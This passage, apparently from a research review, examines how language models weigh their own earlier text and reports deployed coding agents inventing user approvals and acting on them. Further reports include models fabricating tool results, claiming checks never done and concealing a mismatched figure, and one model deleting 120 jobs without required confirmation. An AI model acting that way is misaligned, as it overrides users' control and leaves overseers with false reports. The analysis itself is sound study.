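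Other signals associated with the assistant appear outside its messages. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports a bias, linked to the assistant, that can be measured while the model processes the user's message. In OLMo models, this bias appears during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the same stage at which G. and Lindsey found that the drop in entropy on a model's own text spread beyond the assistant's turns.

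Style and tag can conflict without anyone trying to mislead the model. A user may paste an earlier answer back into the chat and ask for changes, or a harness may store the model's summary and return it as a tool result. The text then sounds like the assistant but has another role's tag. Li and colleagues used neutral descriptions, so their results can't show how a model would treat such text, but the findings on style suggest that the tag would often be too weak to keep the model from treating the text as the assistant's.

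### Does size matter?

The studies disagree about whether larger models keep better track of sources. Ranjan and colleagues suggested, based on the six models in the word-pair test, that the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, matters more than the total number.

Li and colleagues ranked their 25 models by whether they had neither ability, only an index, or both an index and recognition. This ranking had almost no relation to active parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.09. The correlation with total parameters was 0.42. For the 16 models with published scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the correlation with those scores was 0.07.

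Individual models show why the correlation with active parameters is so low. gpt-oss-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters per token, claimed 78% of its own messages, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, which uses all 36 billion, claimed none. The most direct conflict involves Llama 3.3, the 70-billion-parameter model that did best in the word-pair test. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a version of that model further trained in reasoning, had an index only at the start of its reply and said "you" slightly less often for its own messages than for the others.

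The newer study is stronger evidence because it covers about four times as many models, but it doesn't settle the question. With 25 models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.3 to 0.5. The link with total parameters is also weak evidence, since the researchers tested three such correlations and this one only just reached significance (P = 0.04). Larger and smaller models also differ in their training, age and templates. For example, the three largest models in the study all recognised their own messages, but their templates all add formatting to assistant messages.

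The two studies also set different tasks. In the word-pair test, every second word had the assistant's tag, so the tag was never a clue and the model had to check the user's earlier message. A model could have a perfect self-index and still fail to find that message, or it could find the message easily without distinguishing its own messages from everyone else's. Even a clear effect of model size on one task would therefore not show that size helps with the other.

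## How much weight models give to their own earlier statements

A model that repeats its earlier guess of 1931 may be giving its own text undue weight, or it may be treating the guess as it would treat a date from a user. The most direct test is to attribute the same sentence to someone else. If the model then relies on the year less, it was giving its own text extra weight. Several well-known findings about models and their mistakes come from other kinds of comparison, so they are weaker evidence of source confusion than they may seem.

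### The same mistake in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same wrong answer in either the user's message or the assistant's turn. In one version of Tsui's example, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and Tsui prefills the wrong answer in the assistant's turn for the model to continue. The model corrected the user but ended its own turn without correcting the 3.

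Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

B = 1 − Aₘ / Aᵤ

Here Aₘ is the share of questions the model ends up answering correctly when the mistake is in its own turn, and Aᵤ is the share when the same mistake is in the user's message. If a model recovers from 80% of the user's mistakes and 20% of its own, B is 75%. A negative B means that the model recovers from its own mistakes more often than from the user's.

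The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems and 448 harder maths problems. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that answer without reasoning first. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that allowed a prefill, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

The two versions differ in more than who is credited with the mistake. An assistant turn that ends with "The answer is 3" looks complete, so the most likely next token is the one that ends the turn, whereas a user's message always calls for a reply. A model may therefore leave its own mistake uncorrected because the turn looks finished, not because it gives extra weight to what it wrote. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary the role and the position of the mistake separately, and makes claims only about conversational role, not authorship.

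One result suggests that much of the effect comes from models stopping after a mistake. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake cut the blind spot by 89.3%. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, not far below the 89.4% it reached with reasoning on. If the model gave its own statement great weight, a single word would probably not have been enough to make it correct the mistake.

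Tsui also found that the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on the last token of a mistake differed in a consistent direction depending on whether the mistake was in the user's turn or the model's own. Shifting the activations toward the user's version generally made the models correct more of the mistakes in their own turns. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work differently. When Tsui made the shift very strong, Llama sometimes opened a new assistant turn before correcting the mistake, as if it were answering a user. The direction may therefore represent the model's place in the conversation as much as who made the statement.

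Training data probably explains much of the blind spot. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in five collections of answers used to train ordinary chat models. The median answer contained none, while the medians in two collections of reasoning traces were 30 and 170. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces shrank its blind spot by 76%, and models built for reasoning had small or negative blind spots.

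The models hadn't generated the mistakes behind the 64.5% figure, so generating them can't explain it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) nonetheless describes the open question as why generating a token suppresses a model's ability to detect the error in it.

Tsui also collected errors that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message. The models caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These rates aren't comparable with the 64.5% figure, because the models may not have known how to fix many of the errors they missed. The result suggests that a model sometimes knows enough to correct a mistake but doesn't do so in its own turn, although models might catch a few errors in any answer they check a second time.

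### Generated passages against retrieved ones

Earlier work compared different texts instead of attributing the same text to different sources. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models on general-knowledge questions. For each question, a search program retrieved a passage from Wikipedia and a language model wrote one of similar length. The researchers kept the questions where exactly one of the two passages led the tested model to the right answer. They then gave the model both passages in random order and recorded which one its answer matched.

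Their measure, DiffGR, shows how far a model favours the generated passages:

DiffGR = (ρ_gen − ρ_ret) / (ρ_gen + ρ_ret)

The term ρ_gen is the share of answers that match the model's answer from the generated passage alone, and ρ_ret is the same share for the retrieved passage. A score of 1 means the model always follows the generated passage, and −1 means it always follows the retrieved one.

On one set of questions where only the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 followed the passage it had generated 67.8% of the time and the retrieved one 12.9%. Its DiffGR was therefore 0.68, whereas a model that always chose correctly would have scored −1. GPT-4 answered 17.7% of such questions correctly, compared with 91.3% when its own passage was the right one.

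The models also preferred passages that other models had written. GPT-3.5 had a DiffGR of 0.63 with passages by Llama 2 13B, slightly below its score with its own passages. Llama 2 13B scored 0.58 with its own passages and 0.40 with GPT-3.5's. Three of the four models favoured their own passages most, but each pairing of models used different questions and texts, so authorship may not explain the gap.

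Part of the preference came from the qualities of the text. The generated passages used more of the question's own words, and the models favoured them more when this difference was larger. The generated passages were also complete, while the retrieved ones were fixed-length pieces of Wikipedia articles. When the researchers cut the generated passages off in a similar way, GPT-3.5's DiffGR fell from 0.75 to 0.48 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.61 to 0.22. A passage that answers the question directly and fully would presumably have the same advantage whoever it was attributed to.

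The preference was about as strong on questions where the model's answer without any passage matched neither of the two, so agreement with parametric memory was not the main cause. All four models are now several generations old, so these figures are not a guide to current models.

### Loyalty to a first answer

A model's own earlier answer can influence it even when that answer is a single letter, which can't persuade through style or completeness. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked for a final choice, either leaving the model's first answer visible or replacing the letter with "xx".

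The same message described another language model's answer and gave that model's accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. The table shows how often Gemma changed its answer. The 12% is calculated from the published averages.

| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
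| Disagreed | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Withheld | about 12% | 0% |
| Agreed | close to 0% | 0% |

Seeing its first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, measured from the probabilities it gave to the two options. When the first answer was hidden and Gemma received no advice, its average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. Seeing the answer gave Gemma no new information about the city, so the increase was unwarranted.

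But Gemma gave disagreement too much weight as well. Suppose it is 80% confident in its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as the rule prescribes when the adviser disagreed. A fall that large here would leave it at about 37%, and it would switch. When the adviser agreed, its confidence changed by 1.1 times the prescribed amount. An adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin flip and should have no effect, but when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma still switched about half the time from an initial confidence of 77%. Gemma therefore gave in too easily when its first answer was hidden, and showing it that answer made it switch less.

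Hiding an answer changes what the context contains as well as whom the answer is attributed to. The table also allows a rough comparison of the effect of attribution. When Gemma's own answer was hidden and the adviser's matching answer was visible, Gemma almost never switched, and its confidence rose by about 0.17. The same letter therefore had a similar effect when it came from someone else. The adviser's stated accuracy justified most of that rise in confidence, but nothing justified the rise when Gemma saw its own answer.

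Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the model was just copying its first answer. They asked it which of two numbers was even, which it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, the model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers and 8.8% of its own correct ones. It was therefore still using the question, although it kept about a quarter of the wrong answers. GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview also changed their answers less often when their first answer was visible.

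Models also judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own, as Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026).

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A wrong answer can also lower the accuracy of later answers that don't build on it. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number. In each turn, the user named a word and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

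Accuracy fell as the conversation went on, which could have been an effect of length alone. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were correct, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Increasing model size reduced the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors.

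The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest that the model continues the pattern in its context, much as it imitates worked examples from a user. If so, a list of someone else's wrong answers in the same format might have a similar effect. The researchers varied the amount of error but kept every answer in the assistant's turns, so their result shows that errors in the context cause more errors, but not that the model gives its own errors special weight.

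Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training with rewards may have made the models aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, or that the models may have treated each turn independently because the system had removed their earlier reasoning. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers, which suggests that they recalculated the total from the user's messages. Ignoring unreliable answers was enough in this task, though it doesn't require recognising that they are wrong.

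For models without thinking, showing only the last few turns also helped, because their context then contained fewer errors. This works only when the model doesn't need the older turns. Asking models to recheck their previous total gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up context space and contained mistakes.

The same pattern may appear in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed attempts by agents and judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated shopping task and 48% in a simulated household. These are loose estimates, because an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it can't do the task. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) also note that repetition alone can't establish that a later error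 depended on an earlier one. Planting the errors, as in the running-total experiment, avoids this problem.

### The model's mistakes and the user's

Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, compared mistakes in the assistant's turns with mistakes by the user. In one condition, the user asks for a solution and suggests a wrong answer. In the other, the assistant's earlier turns contain a wrong answer, often repeated, and the user never objects. The researchers call it pigeonholing when a model then repeats the mistake or settles on too narrow a set of answers.

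They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on programming problems, spatial maths problems and controversial claims. For each claim, they first found which side the model usually took, then put the opposite view in its context.

| Average effect | Assistant's earlier turns | User's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Programming: fall in accuracy | 36% | 45% |
| Spatial maths: fall in accuracy | 37% | 39% |
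| Controversial claims: answers on the opposite side | 28% | 18% |

On the programming problems, the assistant had made mistakes in five turns and the user had made a single suggestion. More mistakes normally do more harm. In three small open models, accuracy on six other tests fell by 10% to 42% after one mistake in the assistant's turns and by 24% to 62% after five. If one suggestion from the user outweighed five turns of mistakes by the assistant, the models were probably giving each mention by the user more weight than each mention by the assistant, which is the opposite of giving undue weight to their own text.

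On controversial claims, by contrast, the models moved further toward a view that seemed to be their own than toward one the user held. Before any prompting, they gave their less usual answer less than 5% of the time. Wording may contribute to both results. A user who writes "I think the correct answer is" about a program may seem to want agreement. In a debate, a model that has apparently taken a side may aim to stay consistent with it.

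Results from seven small open models are also mixed. Nam and colleagues gave them hard multiple-choice science questions, planted a randomly chosen wrong option as the mistake, and measured how many of each model's wrong answers matched it. With three wrong options, about a third would match by chance. In four models, the share was higher after two mistakes in the assistant's turns than after one by the user. In the other three, it was higher after the user's single mistake.

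Even a good answer can make a model's later replies less varied. When Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions from real users 50 times each, it gave an average of 49.4 different replies per question. The average fell to 33.8 after one of its own replies had appeared in two earlier turns, and to 7.9 after five. When the user had suggested the same kind of reply just once, the average was 28.1, lower than after two assistant turns. Repetition again seems to matter at least as much as whether the text is attributed to the model or the user.

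Nam and colleagues also trained three small models on conversations with planted mistakes, rewarding them for correct answers. Compared with the same training without planted mistakes, accuracy improved by an average of 43% when the assistant's turns contained errors and 60% when the user's message did. Similar training helped with both, which suggests that the two problems partly overlap. However, the trained models did not reliably get better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts. Ignoring a planted error lets a model use the ability it already has, but doesn't help when the model doesn't know the answer.

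### False steps in a chain of thought

Reasoning models usually recover when someone inserts a false step into their chain of thought. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct reasoning by nine open models, cut it off at one of five points, changed the text there and had the same model continue. They added a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, Wikipedia text or the start of reasoning about another subject.

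Each model wrote eight continuations for each case, and the researchers counted a recovery if at least five reached the right answer. Most models recovered nearly every time. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. Early changes did more harm than late ones. The strongest models were still more than 99% accurate after five wrong steps with some reasoning between them.

Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. After a false claim about a rule for multiplying any two-digit number by 9, one model wrote, "Wait, no, that's not quite right," and returned to the problem. A classifier found doubt in 15.3% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning. The share rose sharply after an inserted passage and returned to normal within about five sentences.

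Removing doubt from the text seemed to do harm. When another model paraphrased the earlier reasoning without changing its content, doubt in the sentences that followed fell to 7.6%. Paraphrasing also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including adding false facts, and it shortened the remaining reasoning in seven of the nine models. The models apparently picked up the more confident style and checked less, so a model's earlier text can mislead it even when it contains no false statements.

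Adding "Wait" after the change tested whether doubt itself helps models recover. On logic problems, it increased recovery by up to 20 percentage points after the start of unrelated reasoning, but by less than one point after a wrong step. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement. Recovery also took more reasoning, as a wrong step made the remaining reasoning 9% to 32% longer in eight of the nine models.

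In a further experiment, von Recum and colleagues varied which model had written the reasoning. They had one model begin a chain, inserted a change and let another model continue. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models in the study, recovered in 99.3% of cases from its own chains and in 97.1% from those of the smallest model. The smallest model recovered in 65.3% of cases from its own chains and in 67.1% from QwQ-32B's. Recovery depended far more on the ability of the continuing model than on which model had written the chain. In each case the text appeared where the continuing model's own reasoning would be, so the experiment tested the effect of who wrote the text, not of whom it was attributed to.

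Models may handle their natural mistakes less well than these recoveries suggest. The researchers used only problems that every model could solve, and they planted each false step in otherwise correct reasoning, which made it easier to spot. When a model makes a mistake on its own, the same misunderstanding may affect several steps.

In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined such natural mistakes in two small Qwen3 models. Each model worked through 2,500 problems, and a larger model located the faulty step in each wrong answer. If the step stated a false fact, the larger model rewrote it as a separate question. In nearly 70% of these cases, the small model answered the separate question correctly. Hu and colleagues conclude that the small model had learned the fact but that the surrounding reasoning led to the error.

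The 70% figure alone doesn't establish this. Suppose a model gets a fact right 80% of the time, whatever the context. If a researcher collects the occasions when it was wrong and asks the question again on its own, the model will still be right about 80% of the time. Asking each question many times, both within the reasoning and alone, would separate the effect of context from chance. The context also includes the original problem, so even a real effect might not come from the model's own words.

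A model is most likely to recover from a mistake when it can reason before it answers and its context contains something that contradicts the mistake. A false step stands out among correct ones, and a model with a wrong running total can add up the numbers again. The guess about the Calder Street baths is harder to catch because the leaflet gives no opening date, so it doesn't contradict 1931. A model that doubted the year could describe it as unconfirmed or search for a better source, but it couldn't find the right year by rereading the leaflet.

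### The cost of an unchecked guess

The example of the plaque shows how one guess can affect the rest of a task. The numbers here are invented, and the calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The year 1931 has a 60% chance of being right.
- The model has ten more steps to complete, and four of them use the year. A step that uses a wrong year is always wrong.
- Every other step has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the rest, and the model never goes back to correct one.

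Each step that uses the year then has a 0.60 × 0.98 ≈ 59% chance of being right. If each step succeeds with probability p, all t steps succeed with probability pᵗ. Ten steps that use a correct year therefore have a 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82% chance of all being right. If the year is a guess, that chance falls to 0.60 × 0.82 ≈ 49%.

Self-conditioning would make this worse. Suppose a wrong year also lowers the accuracy of the six unrelated steps from 98% to 90%. The chance that all six are right falls from 89% to

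0.60 × 0.98⁶ + 0.40 × 0.90⁶ ≈ 74%

A small fall in accuracy matters more over a long task. Sinha and colleagues give the approximate number of steps that a model can complete with probability s as

H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

At 98% accuracy per step, a model has at least an even chance of completing up to 34 steps without a mistake, compared with only six steps at 90% accuracy.

So far, the calculation would be the same if the user had guessed the year. Who is credited with the guess matters only if it changes how the model treats it. Suppose the model can look up the year and checks it once before continuing. It never replaces a correct year, and it corrects a wrong one 80% of the time if the user supplied it but 30% of the time if the model did. These rates give a blind spot of 62.5%, close to the average that Tsui measured.

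If we ignore self-conditioning, the chance that the year is right after the check is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 92% for the user's guess and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 72% for the model's own. The chance of completing all ten steps without a mistake is then about 75% with the user's guess and 59% with the model's. Undue weight on the model's own text accounts for this 16-percentage-point difference, and the rest of the risk comes from relying on a guess at all.

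## Reports of confusion in deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the words and the role tags. Since January 2026, users of programming agents have reported cases during ordinary use in which the agent wrote a message in the user's name and then acted on it.

### Orders that nobody gave

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, the programmer Gareth Dwyer (2026) described two cases. In the first, Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. Claude found five real ones, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft. When Dwyer asked whether it had done that, Claude replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then corrected the errors and published the article again.

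In the second case, Claude was looking for cheap flights and asked whether it should search again for some missing routes. It then answered its own question as if it were Dwyer, thanking Claude, picking out a fare of $875 and promising to check the missing routes by hand.

Dwyer's *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026) also includes cases from other users. A Reddit user showed Claude writing "Tear down the H100 too" and then claiming that the user had given this order. (An H100 is a costly chip for running AI models.) Another user, nathell, shared a transcript in which Claude asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and then treated its own question as the user's approval.

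In April 2026, Edward James Young reported the same problem in *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*. Young, a co-founder of Geodesic Research, had left Claude Code running in a loop to monitor the training of other models. Between checks, it sometimes wrote a message beginning with "Human:" and then obeyed it, in some cases changing how it monitored the training. Young gave two examples, one from Claude Opus 4.6 and one from Opus 4.7.

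A commenter on Young's post described a case in which Claude accepted that a message had not come from the user. Claude had asked whether to commit some work and update a file of instructions. A notice then appeared that a background task had finished, followed by the words "Yes, please commit," and a detailed request for the update. Claude began to act. The user interrupted and denied having typed this, and Claude replied that the message "appeared as if it came from you but wasn't yours". This reply is weak evidence that Claude could recognize the error by itself, because the user had just pointed it out. Dwyer, by contrast, had only asked a question, and Claude blamed Dwyer.

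The problem also occurs outside Claude Code. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a user of the programming tool Cursor reported that an agent running on Opus 4.7 had offered options, and that a message the user had not sent then appeared. The message contained a date, a time and "I choose B" in Chinese, and the agent treated it as the user's decision.

Models can also attribute supplied evidence to the user. One user of an assistant with web search complained that Claude 3.7 kept insisting the user was "showing" it information that the assistant's own searches had found. Claude seemed to treat old search results as files that the user uploaded again with every message. It misidentified who supplied the text but did not invent any.

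### What the reports establish

These cases show that the error occurs in ordinary use, with several versions of Claude and more than one harness. They also show some of the harm it causes. Dwyer's draft went online with its errors, and Young's agent changed how it monitored the training. The Cursor user lost part of a paid usage allowance to repeated requests, received about $30 in compensation and stopped using the product.

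Dwyer had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, and some readers replied that nobody should give an agent so much access. Dwyer called this a separate issue. Tighter permissions would have limited the damage, but Claude could still have invented the order. An instruction such as "deploy only after I approve" gives little protection if the agent can write the approval itself.

The reports can't show how often the error happens, because nobody counted the sessions without it. Dwyer saw it several times in one day and then not again for months. Dwyer also suspects that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. An invented "that's enough, thanks" is easy to miss. On the other hand, Dwyer's second article reached the top of the forum Hacker News, and such attention prompts reports that people might otherwise not have made.

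The reports also do not establish the cause. Dwyer first blamed the harness. Others blamed the model, and some noticed that the error seemed to occur in very long conversations.

### Three explanations

If the harness is at fault, Claude would write some text, perhaps as part of its reasoning, and the harness would store it with the user's tag and send it back in the next request. Claude would then read the text as an order from the user and follow it. When Claude later said "that was your message", it would be reading the tag correctly, but the harness would have applied the wrong tag.

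Harnesses do make mistakes of this kind. In release notes published no later than June 22, 2026, Anthropic reported fixing a fault that made Claude Code treat messages from scheduled tasks and other programs as keyboard input. Before the fix, such a message could approve an action that was waiting for permission. Cursor's staff confirmed a related fault in the case of the invented choice. Cursor sometimes sent the model a message saying that its reply had been interrupted and asking it to continue, when the reply was complete. In another Cursor case, *Raw xml pre-filled message after /loop*, an internal notice about a finished task appeared in the user's input box.

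Alternatively, the model may write the user's message inside its own turn, since a chat model can continue either side of a conversation. The software normally stops generating when the model produces the special token that ends a turn. It does not stop when the model writes "Human:" as ordinary text, so the model can then add a plausible message and carry on as if the user had replied.

Cursor's staff confirmed this fault too. The model sometimes repeated the labels that Cursor puts around a user's message, so its output looked like a real message. The staff later wrote that the unwanted requests to continue had become much less common, but that they were still tracking the invented messages. The commenter's transcript also suggests that the model was the source. Claude Code displayed the invented approval with the symbol it uses for Claude's output and the user's denial with a different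 one. The harness therefore seems to have distinguished the approval from text the user typed, at least when it drew the screen.

*What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) describes the clearest case of a model writing the user's part. In late July 2026, people found that a message such as "see the below —", with nothing after it, could make Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 continue the text instead of answering it. Nicholls generated several hundred replies. Some were requests from imaginary users, and one was a dialogue with speakers labelled "Human" and "Assistant". Others were confessions in Nicholls's name, using details from the saved memory that the chat program gives Claude.

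Whenever Nicholls asked about one of these replies, Claude answered that Nicholls had written it. Some replies changed speaker partway through and presented the earlier part as a passage the user had found or written. The glitch occurred in Anthropic's chat app and through its developer API, so it didn't depend on Claude Code. By early August, Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably in Opus 5. Anthropic may have fixed it, but Nicholls found no public comment from the company.

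These replies show that a model can write a user's message and then misattribute it. However, Nicholls used an odd, unfinished prompt to trigger this, whereas Dwyer had made an ordinary request. The same weakness may explain both cases, but Nicholls's experiment doesn't establish that.

The remaining explanation is that the harness labels everything correctly, but the model gives the role tags too little weight once it has read hundreds of thousands of tokens. Readers told Dwyer that the error tends to appear as a conversation approaches the limit of the context window. They also reported similar errors in other programs, including ChatGPT's website.

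Length can't be necessary for every case, because Nicholls needed only a few words and some saved memory. The pattern that Dwyer's readers noticed could also arise without any effect of length. Suppose an agent has a 0.01% chance of inventing a user's message at each step, however long the conversation. The chance of at least one invention in t steps is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᵗ

If a model had a 0.01% chance of confusing its own text with the evidence at each step, the chance of at least one such error would be 0.2% in a session of 20 steps and 9.5% in a session of 1,000. Most reports would then come from long sessions, even though the risk per step was the same. To show that long contexts weaken the labels that separate a model's text from the evidence, researchers would have to compare the error rate per step early and late in many sessions.

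The three explanations can also combine. A harness might put a notice where the user's answer normally comes, and the model might then write the answer that usually follows.

### Logs that would settle it

A screenshot shows how the harness displayed a message, which may differ from how it labelled the message for the model. An investigator would need the exact requests that the harness sent before and after the invented message, the model's raw output, and a record of what the user typed. These would usually show which explanation is correct.

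| Explanation | Tag on the invented message when the model acts on it | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The harness mislabelled a message | User | Correct the tag and run the step again. The model should stop treating the message as an order. |
| The model wrote a user's message in its own turn | Assistant | Check the raw output. The invented message and the action should follow each other in text the model generated. |
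| Labels lost their effect in a long context | Assistant | Remove unrelated earlier text and run the step again. The error should become rarer. |

An investigator would have to run each step many times, because a model's output varies. The second and third explanations predict the same tag, so only repeated runs can distinguish them. The first row is also hard to interpret if the model wrote the message and the harness then stored it as the user's, because the raw output would point to a fault in the model and the next request would point to a fault in the harness.

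The "user" label in saved sessions can mislead investigators because it can cover text that no person typed. sg4tech's *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* (2026) examined 88 Claude Code sessions containing 17,305 entries under the user role. Tool results made up 86.4% of these entries, and by a rough first estimate, a person could have typed about 13.3%. OpenAI's agent Codex stored tool results separately. In Claude Code, an extra field identifies tool results, so they can still be distinguished from the user's words. But a model that reads this format encounters the user tag mostly on text that no user wrote.

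This may also explain the case of the search results. If the assistant's harness placed them in the user's turn, Claude was following its tags when it insisted that the user was showing them to it. The user reported that the problem had gone away for a while and then returned. A change in the harness could explain this, but so could an update to the model.

Anthropic has continued to change what goes into the user's turn. According to a November entry in its *Changelog* (2026), text that certain add-ons attach to a user's message now stays in the user's turn instead of being sent as a system message.

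### Anthropic's response

According to release notes published by July 10, 2026, Anthropic also changed Claude Code's notices about background tasks to state that no human input has occurred. Anthropic said the change was meant to prevent Claude from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This is close to official confirmation that Claude had acted on approvals nobody gave.

The change fits the case the commenter described to Young, in which the invented "Yes, please commit" came directly after a notice about a background task. It also fits Young's monitoring loops, where the agent repeatedly resumed work without a new message from a person. In both, something other than the user restarted the agent at a point where a user would often have spoken. The change adds information to the model's input, so it would help only if the model was misjudging the situation. It doesn't show whether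 the notice caused the error or only created an opportunity for it.

Neither fix establishes what caused Dwyer's case in January. Anthropic dated the bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning to between March 26 and April 10, so it can't explain Dwyer's case, which came before that period, or the Cursor case, which came after. The commenter's case, from the end of March, does fall within the period.

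Some people have asked why the invented user so often says yes. Milco reports in *Proceed Without Asking* that Claude Code's system prompt (its standing instructions) told the model that the user couldn't answer questions during a task, so asking for permission would block the work. Milco got this text from the agent, which may not have copied it accurately. Such an instruction could explain why Claude acts without approval, but not why it writes the approval in the user's voice. A commenter on Young's post worried that an invented user could let a model skip a test without appearing to disobey anyone.

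The cases don't establish any such motive. Models may invent agreement simply because it is the most common reply to "Shall I commit this?" in their training conversations. In the flight search, the invented user told Claude to stop, although this also released Claude from a task it had failed to finish.

### Invented results and false reports

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, describing the tests they ran on it. System cards give some rates, but mostly for related problems. A model has confused its own text with supplied evidence if it invents a test result and later treats it as the output of a real test. If it instead claims to have run a test without being confused about whether it did, it has made a false report. The user reads the same sentence in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the model's reasoning or its later behaviour.

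*Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, summarises a test from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave models 500 requests that needed a tool they didn't have, such as a database or a program for running code. Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Opus 4.5. The earlier models often wrote both the call to the tool and its result, as if a real program had returned it. In another 500 requests, which were missing an attachment or other material, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything in 93.8% of cases.

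Later models did better still when a tool was missing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model invented a missing tool in 5% of cases, down from 11% for Opus 4.7. It invented missing references in 9% of cases, about the same as Opus 4.7's 8%. Anthropic designed all these requests to tempt the model, so inventions should be far less common in ordinary use.

User reports give a different impression of Opus 4.8. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects complaints about a problem that occurs when Claude Code starts several tool calls at once and one fails. The harness cancels the others, leaving their results empty or missing. Opus 4.8 sometimes filled in the missing results with output it might have received, and in one report it also invented a user's instruction. Some users wrote that the problem disappeared when they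 switched back to Opus 4.7.

If so, the harness made the failures possible, but whether they occurred depended on the model. This needn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because a cancelled call to a real tool is a different situation from a missing tool. yurukusa relies on user reports and sells a handbook on such failures, so these complaints are weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of the two models would be.

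Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains clearer examples of false reporting. In one, the model calculated 5,700 − 2,400 = 3,300 for a multiple-choice question and found that 3,300 was not an option. It guessed which answer the examiner wanted and presented that answer as the result of the calculation. In its reasoning, it decided to leave out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch, so it had not mistaken its guess for a calculation. Fewer than 0.01% of the completions Anthropic monitored were at least this misleading about how the model reached its answer.

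That rate covers internal use, including some test runs, and counts only what the monitoring detected. Anthropic also used summaries to review about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of the model's training. In some of them, Opus 5 claimed to have done checks that don't appear in its reasoning. For a puzzle about folding a cube, it reasoned that the typical answer was B, then told the user that it had compared the diagonals on the faces. Anthropic also found invented program output, file contents and citations, but doesn't say how often they occurred.

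A model can also act without approval when it has not confused its sources. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 5, a reminder told the model to get the user's confirmation in the current turn before deleting anything. The user had earlier asked it to "clean up the batch". Opus 5 decided that this request was confirmation enough and deleted 120 jobs. It correctly identified who had made the request and when, but read more permission into it than the reminder allowed.

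Anthropic scores its models on input hallucination, which means inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool results or the user's earlier messages. This includes source confusion. Opus 5 scored slightly worse than earlier models, but the difference was within the expected noise. The score doesn't show how often models invent approval, because it combines errors about all three sources and averages another model's ratings over about 3,200 test sessions. Anthropic warns that such scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

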